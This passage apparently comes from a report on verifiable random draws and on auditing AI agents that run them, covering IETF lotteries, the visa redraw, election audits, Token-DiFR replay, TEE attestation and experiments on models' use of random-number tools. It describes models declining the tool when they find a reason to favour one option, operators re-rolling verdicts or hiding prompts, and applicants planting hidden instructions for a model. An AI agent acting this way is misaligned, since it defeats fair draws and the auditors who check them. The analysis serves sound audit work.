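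The gap shrinks as the random number gets larger compared with the list. With a 32-bit number and 20 applicants, it is about one part in 200 million. But with 15 million entrants, some would have 287 winning values and others 286, a difference of about a third of one per cent. The IETF's hash has 128 bits, so for 168 names the gap is about one part in 2 × 10³⁶, which Eastlake rightly calls insignificant.

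An agent that has to use a small random number can remove the bias by rejection. In the byte example, it would discard any value from 240 to 255 and take the next one, which leaves exactly 12 values for each applicant. The rule has to state in advance which values the agent discards and where the next one comes from, so that the agent can't use rejection to re-roll a result it doesn't like.

### A list that changed too late

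In August 2006 the NomCom chair drew ten people from a list of 69 (Lange, 2006). He had published the list late, and it included a sitting member of the Internet Architecture Board, who wasn't eligible. That person didn't win a seat, but Lange voided the draw and ran it again with 68 names and a new seed. Only two of the original ten won seats the second time.

Eastlake's 2004 document already tells the organiser to leave doubtful people on the list, never to renumber it, and to skip anyone ineligible whom the draw selects. Each doubtful name then affects at most one seat, whereas deleting a name changes the divisor and can change every seat. If Lange had followed this advice, the first ten would have kept their places.

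The late list was harder to fix. A participant in the IETF mailing-list discussion *Adjusting the Nomcom process* (2006) explained that nobody could be sure the extra name hadn't been added after the seed was public, in order to change the outcome. Removing the name gave whoever compiled the list a choice between two results, and rerunning the draw gave them another chance at a result they wanted. With twenty ineligible names to keep or delete, a dishonest compiler could choose from about a million lists.

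The college's agent would have the same power on a smaller scale. If it sees the seed before deciding whether to include each of three doubtful applicants, it can choose among eight lists, which lets it give applicant 4 roughly a three in four chance of a place.

John Leslie, replying to Lange in the IETF's *NomCom 2006/07* (2006), argued against restarting. He wrote that a redraw made no difference to the randomness, but that people would inevitably suspect somebody had disliked the first result. He added that the people already selected might have spent money changing their plans.

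Later chairs have paid more attention to the order of events. In the IETF's *NomCom 2025-2026 Volunteer Selection Process* (2025), the chair rescheduled the seeds after feedback so that every lottery draw fell after 7 July, the last day for disputing the list. The IETF's *NomCom 2025-2026 Announcement of Eligible Volunteers* (2025) then listed all 192 names in the order the program would use.

The 2026 schedule was tighter. According to the IETF's *NomCom 2026-2027 Volunteer Selection Process* (2026), the final list came out by 8 July, the day of the first of the four lottery draws. The last draw was three days later, so nobody could have computed the committee when the notice appeared, but the schedule left little time to find a mistake in the list.

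### Replacing people who drop out

Some winners turn down their places, so a draw also needs a rule for replacing them. IETF rules require a method that produces an ordered list and that the chair can repeat without losing fairness. The simplest rule is to take the next name on the list, and the 2026 program printed thirteen names for ten seats.

Eastlake notes in a 2024 draft that once the order is public, a winner who declines in effect hands the seat to a known person. In the college's draw, whoever came fourth could offer applicant 17 money to withdraw. Eastlake adds that some people see this as a problem and others don't.

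His optional remedy is for the chair to prepare a secret seed before announcing the public sources, for example with a 20-sided die, and to hash it repeatedly to make a chain of values. Each round of replacements would use a value from the chain to reshuffle the remaining names. Only the chair, who holds the secret, could work out who was next, so the remedy moves the temptation from the winners to the organiser.

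### The visa lottery that picked the early entrants

The United States gives out 50,000 diversity visas a year to people from countries that have sent it few immigrants, and the law requires a strictly random order. For the 2012 round, the State Department received almost 15 million applications over thirty days in the autumn of 2010. Its procedure was to number the applications for each region roughly in order of arrival, have a computer shuffle the numbers, and then take about 100,000 winners from the top.

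The new program for the second step "didn't randomize", as the D.C. Circuit put it in *Smirnov v. Clinton* (2012). It took applications in the order the computer had stored them, so 98 per cent of the winners had applied on the first two days. The other winners were chosen because the database had left gaps on its hard drives during the early rush and filled them with later applications.

The program that drew the 2012 Diversity Visa winners would have picked the same people each time it was run on the same data, so the draw was repeatable but not random. Testing whether the program shuffled the entries would have been easy, but Geisel (2011, *Review of the FY 2012 Diversity Visa Program Selection Process*) found that the testers had confirmed only that each region had the right limit and that the total was correct. The company that wrote the program also tested and deployed it. The State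 Department had dropped a commercial program that had worked for years, and the contractor who ran the old program didn't hear about the change until it was time for the draw.

The State Department posted the results of the 2012 Diversity Visa lottery on 1 May 2011 and took them down on 5 May after complaints about the dates. It voided the results and promised a new selection from the original entries (*Important Notice regarding the 2012 Diversity Visa Program*, 2011).

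By then about 22,000 people had seen that they had won. Some sued to keep their places, and most of the plaintiffs were not selected in the second draw. With 15 million entries for 100,000 places, a typical entrant had about a one in 150 chance, so only around 150 of the 22,000 could expect to win again. The first draw had also been unfair to the millions who applied after the second day, because the department had promised them an equal chance.

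The court upheld the redraw because the first draw was unlawful. It added that giving the visas back to the first winners would be at least as unfair to the second winners. Organisers therefore need to find faults quickly, because after each announcement some people will lose something if the result changes.

The visa redraw is easier to defend than Lange's, because the fault had affected nearly every winner and anyone could see it in the dates. An agent that may redraw whenever it judges that something has gone wrong can use that as an excuse to re-roll a result it dislikes. A repeat policy therefore has to be set before the draw, and it has to describe the faults that void a draw without referring to who won.

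### Citizens' assemblies and unequal chances

Equal chances are not always the aim. A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people who meet to discuss a public question and make recommendations. Organisers usually invite people at random, then choose members from those who volunteer. Volunteers tend to differ from the population, so organisers set quotas for characteristics such as age, sex, region and education.

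Suppose 100 people volunteer for 20 seats in an assembly, and 70 of them have degrees, compared with 30 per cent of adults in the country. To match the country, the assembly needs 6 graduates and 14 non-graduates. A graduate then has a 6 in 70 chance of a seat (about 9 per cent), while a non-graduate has a 14 in 30 chance (about 47 per cent). If the organisers also want two people under 20 and only two have volunteered, both are certain to get in.

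When quotas overlap, an organiser can't draw each group separately, because one person counts towards several quotas. Bailey Flanigan and four colleagues published a method for handling this in Nature in 2021. A computer looks for panels that satisfy every quota and gives each one a probability, so that the volunteer least likely to be chosen has as good a chance as possible. The random step then picks a whole panel. If the computer reduces the possibilities to a thousand numbered panels, three rolls of a ten-sided die are enough to pick one.

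When an assembly is drawn under quotas, the organisers have to fix the quotas, each volunteer's category and the list of panels before the seed exists, because a small change to one quota can produce an entirely different set of panels. A volunteer would check that the draw followed the announced odds, not that it was uniform, and could reasonably ask why those odds were chosen. Deciding to balance the assembly by education but not by income, for example, is a political choice that a random number cannot settle.

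### Audits: fix the records, then roll the dice

Several US states check their election results with risk-limiting audits. Officials pull a random sample of paper ballots, read them by eye and compare them with the machine count. If the sample doesn't support the reported winner strongly enough, they examine more ballots, up to a full hand count. The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will miss a wrong result.

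Under the Colorado Secretary of State's *Rule 25. Post-election audit* (2024), events in most counties follow this order:

- At least 32 days before the election, the state publishes the risk limits.
- On the Friday after the election, it chooses which contests to audit.
- On the tenth day after the election, each county finishes its count for the audit. It uploads a list of where every ballot is stored and a file of how the machines read each ballot, along with the hash of each file.
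- On the thirteenth day, members of the public, chosen at random from those who attend a meeting, take turns to roll a ten-sided die until they have at least 20 digits.
- By midnight, software hashes these digits to choose the ballots, and the state publishes the selection.

The counties have to commit to their records before anybody knows the sample. If a corrupt official has misrecorded 2 per cent of a county's ballots, a random sample of 200 will include at least one of them about 98 per cent of the time. But an official who knew the sample first could correct only those 200 records, and the audit would find nothing. The counties also have to commit to the list of storage places, because the software chooses positions on that list. Anyone who could reorder it after the dice were rolled could make the audit select ballots they knew were recorded correctly.

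According to the Colorado Department of State's *Colorado Begins Post-Election Audit of 2025 Coordinated Election* (2025), the audit's random seed that November was 54023377576816319259. The selection software is open source, so anyone with the counties' storage lists can repeat the selection.

Georgia also uses dice. At the audit of its May 2026 primary, 20 people each rolled one ten-sided die (Homan, 2026, *Georgia officials kicked off an audit of this month's election*). After the November election, randomly picked state employees rolled the 20 dice for an audit of 20 counties (WSB-TV, 2026, *Georgia election 2026*). State employees look less independent than members of the public, though dice rolled in front of witnesses are hard for anyone to control. When people roll in turn, the final roll is the weak point because only ten seeds are still possible. Someone who had run the software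 on all ten and could place the last die could choose among ten samples. Eastlake's advice about the last source addresses this danger.

An AI agent that audits expense claims would need the same sequence. It would publish a hash of the full set of claims, take its seed from a future beacon round, and then open the files selected with that seed. If it picked the files itself, staff could learn its habits, as the attacker did in the patrol test.

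### Dealing cards by telephone

Card games need a random deal in which each player sees only some of the cards. Dealing from a public beacon would show everyone every card, and a casino that deals from a secret seed knows all the hands.

Shamir, Rivest and Adleman (1979), in *Mental Poker*, asked whether two people who might cheat could play a fair game of poker over the telephone without any cards. Stony Brook University's *How to play poker over the telephone* lists what a fair deal requires: every card is equally likely, neither player knows the other's hand, and they can't both hold the same card.

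Shamir and colleagues gave two answers, "no" with a mathematical proof and "yes" with a working protocol. The proof applies to players with unlimited computing power. Suppose the deck has three cards, X, Y and Z, and Alice is dealt Y and Bob is dealt X. Neither player should be able to rule out that the other holds Z, so the messages they have exchanged must be consistent with Bob holding Z and also with Alice holding Z. Each player's private choices affect the other only through the messages, so the same messages could occur when both hold Z, and the protocol would sometimes deal one card twice.

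The working protocol relies on encryption that the players can undo in either order, like two padlocks on one box:

1. Bob encrypts all 52 cards with his secret key, shuffles them and sends them to Alice.
2. Alice picks five and sends them back. Bob decrypts them, and they are his hand.
3. Alice picks five more, adds her own encryption and sends them to Bob.
4. Bob removes his encryption and returns them. Alice removes hers and reads her hand.
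5. After the game, both reveal their keys and check every step.

To encrypt, a player raises the card's number to a secret power and keeps the remainder after dividing by a prime number. With the prime 23 and secret powers of 3 for Bob and 5 for Alice, card 6 becomes 9 under Bob's encryption and then 8 under Alice's. Bob removes his encryption by raising 8 to the power 15, which gives 2. Alice then removes hers by raising 2 to the power 9, which gives 6 again. Alice recovers the card without seeing Bob's key or showing Bob the unencrypted card.

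This encryption leaks some information about the cards. If a card's number is the remainder of a square, its encrypted number is too, under any key. About half of all numbers have this property, so Alice can tell which half an encrypted card came from. If the aces are in one half, she can improve her odds of picking them. Richard Lipton pointed out this kind of flaw, and later protocols used other methods. The protocol in a 1983 paper, also called *Mental Poker*, lets players draw more cards during the game without learning anything about the rest of the deck or the other hands.

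The players have to agree on which number stands for which card before Bob shuffles. They also have to agree on what happens if one of them stops responding, since neither can read a new card without the other's help. They must accept, too, that the final check exposes folded hands and so reveals who was bluffing. An AI agent could avoid all this by dealing the cards itself, but then its operator could see every hand.

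### Decisions the agent would make by judgement

In all these cases, a program can do the hashing, dividing and sorting, and anyone can check its work. The remaining steps require judgment, and an agent that ran the whole procedure would have to make those judgments itself.

Eligibility can be disputed even when the rule is a count. The IETF requires volunteers to have attended at least three of its last five meetings, but in 2006 the office that keeps the records left out people who said they qualified. Sorting this out delayed Lange's list. The college's agent would face vaguer questions, such as whether a foreign qualification meets the entry requirement, or whether two forms with the same birthday and slightly different names come from one person.

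The IETF also allows no more than two committee members from the same employer. In the 2026 draw, five of the first eleven volunteers drawn listed affiliations such as "Huawei Technologies (Ireland) Co., Limited", "Huawei International Pte. Ltd" and "Huawei". The chair treated them as one company and passed over the last three. If he had treated each legal entity as a separate employer, two more Huawei volunteers would have had seats, and the volunteers from Nokia and Zscaler would not. His reading seems plainly right, but under the rules the chair decides this after the draw, when he can see who would gain from it. An agent could instead publish, before the seed exists, a table of which employers count as one.

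In ballot audits, a person has to decide what a smudged or half-filled mark means. Colorado gives this job to a board of voters nominated by the major parties, supplies a written guide, and requires the board to record a disagreement when it isn't unanimous. State officials also use judgement in choosing which contests to audit, because the rule lists factors such as "any cause for concern" about accuracy but doesn't weight them. They choose ten days before the dice roll, so they can't pick contests to suit the sample.

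An agent that makes such decisions early can't use them to steer the draw, but it can still get them wrong or favour somebody. To guard against this, the IETF publishes the list before the draw, gives the community a week to challenge the result, and requires the chair to offer a resolution within 48 hours. Eastlake's 2024 draft adds that the organiser should announce each person they eliminate and the reason.

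In the college's lottery, wrongly excluding an applicant does more damage than most re-rolling. If the agent misreads applicant 9's certificate and leaves them off the list, their chance of a place falls from 15 per cent to zero. Checks of the seed, the hash and the arithmetic would all still pass, and applicant 9 would find out only if the agent had published the list.

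## Checking the language model that runs the draw

Suppose the college's agent reads the twenty applications before the draw and marks applicant 9 "ineligible" because of a foreign certificate. Every check on the random number will still pass, whether or not that decision is right.

Applicant 9 might ask whether the college used the model it named, whether that model wrote the verdict, and whether the verdict was fair. Published methods can give good evidence about which model ran and what it wrote, but none of them proves that the model was impartial.

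### How a seed fixes a model's words

The most direct check is to run the model again on the same application. The rerun can match only if the software makes the same random choices. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, describe the procedure that most serving software uses to make those choices, including the open-source program vLLM:

1. The model gives every possible token a score.
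2. A random number generator, started from a seed, draws a number *u* between 0 and 1 for each token. The software turns it into a noise value, −ln(−ln *u*).
3. The software multiplies the noise by the temperature, adds it to the score and picks the token with the highest total.

Suppose the temperature is 1 and only two words are possible, "eligible" with a score of 2 and "ineligible" with a score of 1. These scores give "eligible" a 73 per cent chance. If the generator draws 0.5 for "eligible" and 0.9 for "ineligible", the noise values are 0.37 and 2.25. Adding the noise to the scores gives 2.37 and 3.25, so the model writes "ineligible".

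Over many seeds, this procedure picks each word with exactly the probability that the scores imply. With a fixed seed, the noise is the same every time, so anyone with the model, the text and the seed can repeat the choice. An operator who could choose the seed would need about four tries to get "ineligible", so the seed has to come from a source the operator can't control, as in the lottery.

### Why a rerun can still differ

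The noise repeats exactly, but the scores may not, because computers round numbers as they add them and the order of addition can change the result. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because rounding discards the 0.1. Subtracting 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of the variation between runs to batching. A server processes several users' requests together, in batches whose size depends on how busy it is. Changing the batch size changes the order in which the chips add numbers. The company asked a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, with no random sampling, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens,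 New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

Fixing the seed doesn't guarantee the same output. *Break Step* (2026) reran prompts in vLLM with the same seed and reproduced the full text only 13 per cent of the time for one small model and 7 per cent for another. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the number or type of chips also changes the answers. Reasoning models are affected most, because a tiny early difference can lead to a different line of reasoning. Two honest runs could therefore give opposite verdicts on a borderline certificate.

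Engineers can remove the variation by making the chips add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. When Thinking Machines did this, all 1,000 answers matched. In a separate speed test, the method increased a workload's running time from 26 seconds to 42. According to *LLM-42* (2026), vLLM and SGLang, another popular serving program, have recently adopted such methods. *CoRun* (2026) got identical tokens on three models whether it ran 32 prompts separately or in one batch, though its answers were at most eight tokens long.

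### Measuring the difference with Token-DiFR

Token-DiFR, a method from Karvonen and colleagues, measures how far a published text is from what a trusted copy of the model would have written with the same seed, rather than requiring an exact match. For each token in the text, the verifier computes the scores, adds the noise and finds the token with the highest total. The difference is that total minus the published token's total, so it is zero when the two tokens match. In the example above, a verifier who found "eligible" in the published text would record a difference of 3.25 − 2.37 = 0.88.

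The verifier caps very large gaps and averages over many tokens. Checking a finished text takes less compute than generating it again, because a model can process the whole text in one pass. In honest runs, more than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly.

Karvonen and colleagues then ran models with deliberate faults, including 4-bit quantisation, which stores each parameter in 4 bits instead of 16. A provider might do this secretly because the smaller model is cheaper to run and its answers usually look much the same.

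The table shows AUCs for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models to check. An AUC is the chance that a random batch of tokens from the faulty set-up scores worse than a random honest batch, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Fault | 100 tokens | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different seed from the declared one | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
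| 4-bit quantisation | 0.978 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Part of the working memory stored in 8 bits | 0.832 | 0.922 | 0.979 | 1.000 |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.528 | 0.556 | 0.624 | 0.769 |

For 4-bit quantisation, the AUC passes 0.999 within 300 tokens, or two to three paragraphs of text. If the verifier may wrongly accuse at most 1 per cent of honest providers, the equivalent score at 300 tokens falls to 0.977, and reaching 1 takes about 1,000 tokens. The temperature change was hard to detect because the honest runs came from several types of chip, which made the comparison less precise. When the verifier and provider used the same hardware and software, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect it.

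Token-DiFR is also harder to cheat than an older check that measures only how probable the text is under the declared model. A provider can pass the older check by running a cheaper model and adjusting the temperature until the average probability looks right. Token-DiFR still detected the cheaper model after this adjustment.

Applicant 9, however, cares about one word, the verdict. If the operator let the model write its assessment and then changed only that word, nearly every token would still match, and the average would hide the change. An auditor could check that word separately. With Qwen3-8B, about one honest token in 1,000 had a gap above 0.21 and one in 10,000 had a gap above 1.89, so a gap of 0.88 on "ineligible" would be suspicious but would not prove tampering.

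A large difference can also have an innocent cause. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues checked five companies that sell access to Llama 3.1 8B, using temperature zero so that they didn't need a seed. Groq's answers were close to the reference copy's, while those of Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more. Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older message format with an older system prompt (the standing instructions that a provider puts before the user's text).

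Hidden instructions could matter more to applicant 9 than a switch to a cheaper model. *AgentProv* (2026) found five services that counted more tokens in a request than the auditors had sent, which suggests that the provider had added text. The surplus was about one token in three cases and seven in another, too little for an elaborate instruction. A dishonest operator could add a longer instruction, such as one to prefer domestic certificates, and even the correct model would follow it.

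Replay needs the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it to check closed models such as Claude or GPT. It also needs the provider's seed and sampling code. *IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes an audit for closed services that uses verifiable computation and keeps the model secret. A full mathematical proof of every step is still far too slow for ordinary use. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes 2,646 seconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter model, or about nine days for 300 tokens.

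The verifier must also have everything the model read. Applicant 9 can supply their own application, but if the agent ranked the applicants against one another, a rerun would need the other nineteen applications too.

### EigenAI's identical runs

In *EigenAI*, Alves, Stephens and colleagues (2026) describe a service that tries to make every run exactly repeatable while keeping the data private. They work for the company that built the service, and the test results are their own.

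Each request specifies the software version, the type of chip, the settings and the seed. The operator runs the model, then publishes an encrypted copy of the request and answer with a signed receipt that contains hashes of both. For a limited time, anyone can dispute the result. If someone does, a committee decrypts the request inside sealed hardware, runs it again and compares the answers byte for byte. If fewer than two-thirds of the committee get the published answer, the operator loses part of its deposit.

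Alves and colleagues tested this with 1,000 prompts on two machines with Nvidia H100 chips. All 10,000 runs matched to the last bit, including the scores behind each token, and the changes slowed the model by only about 2 per cent. Runs on an older Nvidia chip, the A100, never matched runs on the H100, because the two chips round differently. A checker therefore needs the same type of chip as the operator, or the runs won't match even when the operator is honest. Faulty memory also caused mismatches until the team turned on error correction.

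The deposit has the same weakness as one in a commit-reveal draw, because nobody can put a price on a college place. The voting rule also assumes that at least two-thirds of the committee is honest. If more than a third lied, they could get an honest operator punished.

A request can include a commitment to the documents that the model reads, but Alves and colleagues list signed records of an agent's tool calls as future work. If the college's agent used a separate program to fetch applicant 9's file, a perfect rerun would not show that the program had fetched the right file.

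### Sealed hardware that identifies its program

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a sealed part of a processor that can prove to outsiders which program it is running. The machine's owner can't read or alter what happens inside. An outsider checks it by remote attestation:

1. The processor hashes the program and its settings as it loads them.
2. The outsider sends a fresh random number.
3. The processor signs the hash and the random number with a secret key that the hardware protects.
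4. The outsider checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates, compares the hash with the approved one, and confirms that the random number is the one they sent. This last check stops the owner from reusing an old report.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) applies this to a case much like the college's. A public agency uses a language model to score grant applications and wants to keep the model and scoring rules secret so that applicants can't tailor their proposals to them. Applicants want evidence that the agency applied the rules it had approved.

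In Bicakci's design, the agency first publishes a signed list of hashes for the approved model, scoring rules and instructions. For each application, the TEE signs a bundle containing the hash of the original file, the hash of the text the model read, the model's output and a time stamp. Applicant 9 could use this bundle to confirm that the college had assessed the file they sent, that it had used the approved model and rules, and that nobody had edited the verdict afterwards. Bicakci prefers that an independent body hold the approved list, because a college that kept its own list could approve a biased configuration.

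The design also deals with applicants who hide instructions to the model in white text or file metadata. Software removes anything a human reader couldn't see and records what looked suspicious. The software runs outside the TEE, so an auditor would have to repeat the cleaning to check that nothing else was removed. Bicakci concedes that no set of rules will catch every trick.

Bicakci's bundle doesn't record how many times the agency ran the model, so someone could run it repeatedly and keep the verdict they preferred. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) argues that attestation should also cover the sampling settings, filters and any steering of the model's output, with a signed log of every change. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) describes a package of safety rules that shipped with most of its rules silently unloaded. Attestation would still have confirmed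 that it was the right package.

Everyone also has to trust the chip's manufacturer. Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from TEEs through side channels, which are indirect clues such as timing and power use.

### When the right model is unfair

Proving which model ran does not prove that it was impartial. If the approved model marks down foreign certificates, every replay will still match and every attestation will still be valid. Bicakci writes that remote attestation "does not certify that the model made a good decision". The model may have picked up biases in training, or the scoring rules may favour one style of writing. Bicakci cites research in which models' scores for grant proposals partly agreed with experts' scores, but also varied with a proposal's length, its framing and signs of the applicant's institution.

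Cryptographic fairness audits come closest to a proof of impartiality. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) describes one called OATH, which lets an auditor check a model's fairness without seeing the model. OATH tests the model on a chosen dataset, and later on the questions that users asked. The result holds only for that data and for the definition of fairness used in the test. Either the model's owner or the auditor may supply the initial dataset, and an owner could choose examples on which the model looks fair. OATH also assumes that the owner, the auditor and the users don't collude.

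### The model as a trusted third party

*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) starts from an old problem in cryptography, in which two people want to know who is richer without revealing how much money they have. A third party they both trust could hear both amounts, name the richer person and then forget what they heard. Cryptographic protocols can replace this third party only for questions that can be written as a precise calculation.

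Shumailov and colleagues at Google and Google DeepMind argue that a capable model could do the same for questions that need reading and judgement. In what they call a Trusted Capable Model Environment, the parties agree in advance on the model, the prompt, and the permitted inputs and outputs. In one example, research groups submit private lists of their projects and learn only whether they are competing. A model could also compare sealed bids on quality as well as price and announce only the winner.

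The argument works only if everyone trusts the model to be fair and capable of the task. Shumailov and colleagues tested capability with a puzzle whose answer is easy to check. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash 1,000 random networks of points, each with a proposed colouring, and asked whether any two linked points had the same colour. The model was right 35 per cent of the time. It is several generations old, and current models would probably do much better.

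The harder objection is that full attestation needs an open model, because outsiders must be able to inspect what they are approving. But an applicant with a copy of the model can privately rewrite their application until it gets a high score. A closed model makes this harder, but the parties then have to take more on trust.

The argument also depends on the model keeping no state, so that it can't remember one party's secrets or treat somebody differently because of an earlier request. Shumailov and colleagues say that TEEs on Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips had no way to guarantee this, so operators would need burdensome measures such as switching the machine off and on between uses. Statelessness is also a drawback for a neutral intermediary, because the model can't notice that the operator keeps rerunning the same ranking, and it needs something else to store the hidden number in a guessing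 game.

Finally, the model must reveal nothing beyond the agreed output. Limiting its answers to "yes" or "no" helps, but each answer can still reveal up to one bit. A party allowed to ask twenty well-chosen questions can therefore identify one secret among a million.

Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, built a similar system and measured how much it leaked. They ran three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters inside TEEs. The hardware signs hashes of the model's weights, the private inputs and the output, so each party can confirm that the system used their data unchanged.

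In one task, the model answered questions about a private document in which certain names, places and dates were secret. When Duddu and He asked questions designed to extract the secrets, two of the three unprotected models revealed them every time and the third did so 57 per cent of the time. The TEE worked as intended, but it does not control what a model writes in its answer.

Duddu and He then trained the models to resist such questions, added a second model to check every answer, and had the system rewrite those that failed. This cut word-for-word leaks to about 1 per cent, though the rate was between 1 and 5 per cent for questions that sought the secrets indirectly. An answer that took two or three seconds needed another 8.6 seconds for the check, and 29.4 more if the system had to rewrite it. Attestation itself added less than 0.2 per cent.

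These leakage figures are probably too low. Duddu and He acknowledge that they counted only secrets that an automatic tool had identified. They also used the same model, Qwen3-8B, to check answers for paraphrased secrets and to judge afterwards whether any had got through, so the judge could miss the same paraphrases as the check. They assumed that the hardware maker was honest and did not consider side-channel attacks on TEEs.

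### Leaving the draw to ordinary code

The simpler approach is to have ordinary code make the draw and the model only explain it. A short program can hash a seed with each of twenty names and sort the results. It works with whole numbers, so it gives the same answer on every computer. Applicant 9 can rerun it on a laptop without needing the model's weights or a matching chip, or having to trust a manufacturer.

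*Causal Agent Replay* (2026), which describes a tool for finding out why agents fail, divides agents in the same way. The tool reruns the ordinary code around the model exactly, but records the model's output because it might differ on a rerun. The colouring experiment also supports the division. Shumailov and colleagues noticed that Gemini wrote a correct program for checking a colouring more often than it checked one correctly itself, and they suggest combining models with conventional computing and cryptography. Commit-Score-Reveal, the guessing-game protocol, likewise leaves the scoring to code.

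A model can still write the program for the draw. The college would publish the program before the seed exists, and applicants could inspect it or test it on made-up names. If the model picked the winners itself, applicants would have nothing comparable to inspect.

The best argument for using a model as a neutral intermediary is that it can make judgements before the draw, such as who is eligible, that no short program can make. Replay or attestation can show which model made a judgement and what it read. In Bicakci's design, people make the final decision and record where they disagree with the model, so applicant 9 has someone to appeal to.

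After the draw, the model can tell applicants what happened and how to check it. It may name the wrong applicant or misstate the rule, but that would not change who won, and applicant 9 could find the mistake by comparing the model's message with the program's output.

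## Requiring and training agents to use verifiable draws

Ordinary code can make a draw that applicant 9 can rerun, but somebody still has to make sure the agent uses that code. The agent must call a randomising tool instead of writing down a name, other people must be able to check the tool's output, and the agent must have no way to skip the tool or overrule its result. An agent can meet one of these conditions and fail the others. The three agents that each claimed to have won the contest for leader had all called working random number generators, but none could check another's number.

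### Six models with a random number tool

Foster tested what six models do when they have a randomising tool but can choose whether to use it. Three were open models that Foster ran on local hardware (Google's Gemma 4 31B, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning), and three were commercial models (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash). All six reasoned step by step before answering. The tool returned a random number between 0 and 1, and Foster told the models that they could ask for up to four numbers and decide how to use them.

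In one task, Foster gave a model two letters and told it to choose one with a stated probability, which took nine values from 1 to 99 per cent. The open models answered 480 times at each probability and the commercial models 120 times, always in a fresh conversation. Foster rotated the letters and their order so that any bias toward one letter would cancel out.

The error is the gap between how often a model chose the letter and how often it should have, averaged over the nine probabilities. Without the tool, the six models had errors of between 15 and 19 percentage points, which means that they hardly randomised at all. A model that always gives the likelier letter, and splits its answers evenly at 50 per cent, has an error of 15.4 points. Its error is no higher because it is only slightly wrong when the odds are extreme.

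With the tool, the errors fell to between 0.9 and 3.0 points. Even a perfect randomiser would have an error of about 1.3 points over 480 answers and 2.5 over 120 by chance, so there was almost nothing left to improve. The models called the tool in all but 34 of 16,200 decisions.

Showing a model its earlier choices was a poor substitute. When Foster asked models to choose between two letters with even odds ten times in a row, listing their previous answers each time, Gemma 4 chose each letter exactly five times in all 48 runs, and Qwen3.8 did so in 46. A fair coin gives exactly five heads in ten tosses only about a quarter of the time. In the runs that split evenly, the tenth choice could be predicted from the first nine.

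### When models decline the tool

In the other task, the models had to work out for themselves that they should randomise. Foster used a version of matching pennies, a game in which two players choose at the same time. Row picks Top or Bottom, and Column picks Left or Right. Row wants a match, either Top with Left or Bottom with Right, and Column wants to avoid one.

With a base prize of $10, Column gets $20 for a mismatch and $10 for a match. Row gets $10 for a mismatch and $20 for matching on Bottom and Right. For matching on Top and Left, Row gets $20, $40 or $80, depending on the version of the game.

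If Row plays Top more often to chase the big prize, Column can play Right, and Row will rarely collect. Row's safe strategy is to play Top exactly half the time, whatever the prize, because Column then averages $15 from either choice and has no pattern to exploit. The prize changes only how Column should play. In the $80 version, Column should play Left one time in eight, so that Row averages $18.75 from Top (an eighth of $80 plus seven eighths of $10) and the same from Bottom.

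Without the tool, every model playing Row chose Top in at least 95 per cent of replies when the prize was largest. Human players chose Top 96 per cent of the time in a 2001 experiment by Goeree and Holt that used the same game. Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 and Haiku often worked out the equilibrium odds, mostly correctly, and then argued for a single choice, according to a sample of replies that Foster read. In one reply, Gemma wrote that in equilibrium it would be flipping a coin, continued "But since I have to pick one", and chose Top.

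The table shows the results when Foster offered the tool. The prize columns give the share of decisions, in both roles, in which the model asked for a number. The error is now the average gap from the equilibrium odds, in percentage points. Perfect play would give an error of about 1.9 for the commercial models and 1.0 for the open ones.

| Model | Tool use, smallest prize | Tool use, largest prize | Error without tool | Error with tool |
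|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 99% | 99% | 17.3 | 2.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 99% | 85% | 19.5 | 4.8 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 97% | 93% | 25.2 | 5.4 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 96% | 56% | 22.2 | 8.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 38% | 17.1 | 12.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 98% | 2% | 18.5 | 19.1 |

Gemma used the tool in 98 per cent of decisions at the smallest prize but in 7 per cent across the two larger prizes, where having the tool did not improve its play.

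Foster writes that some models decline the tool as their own prize rises. That can't be the whole explanation, because only Row's prize rises. Column's prizes stay the same, yet Gemma's use of the tool as Column still fell from 1,410 times in 1,440 decisions to 43. In both roles, the models may have used the tool to break ties and stopped when they found an argument for one option. At the smallest prize the game is symmetrical, so reasoning gives no argument for either option. In the runs without the tool, Gemma called its choice arbitrary in about 40 per cent of replies at that prize, and in about 1 or 2 per cent once the prize was larger.

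If so, the result is worrying for a neutral intermediary. An agent will readily use a random number generator when twenty applicants look identical, but it most needs to use one when it has noticed a reason to prefer applicant 4.

Foster also estimated how much an opponent who had studied these habits could gain, by finding the best counter-move to half of a model's replies and scoring it against the other half. Even with the tool available, an opponent playing against Qwen3.8, Gemini, Gemma or Nemotron could earn 4 to 14 per cent more than in equilibrium. For Haiku and Luna, any gain was too small to detect. People who delegate to the same model may share its habits, so an opponent could learn them from one customer and use them against another.

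A lottery is closer to the task with stated odds, because everyone knows in advance that each applicant should have the same chance. Foster recommends stating the odds and supplying the tool whenever the right odds are known.

### A number without a proof

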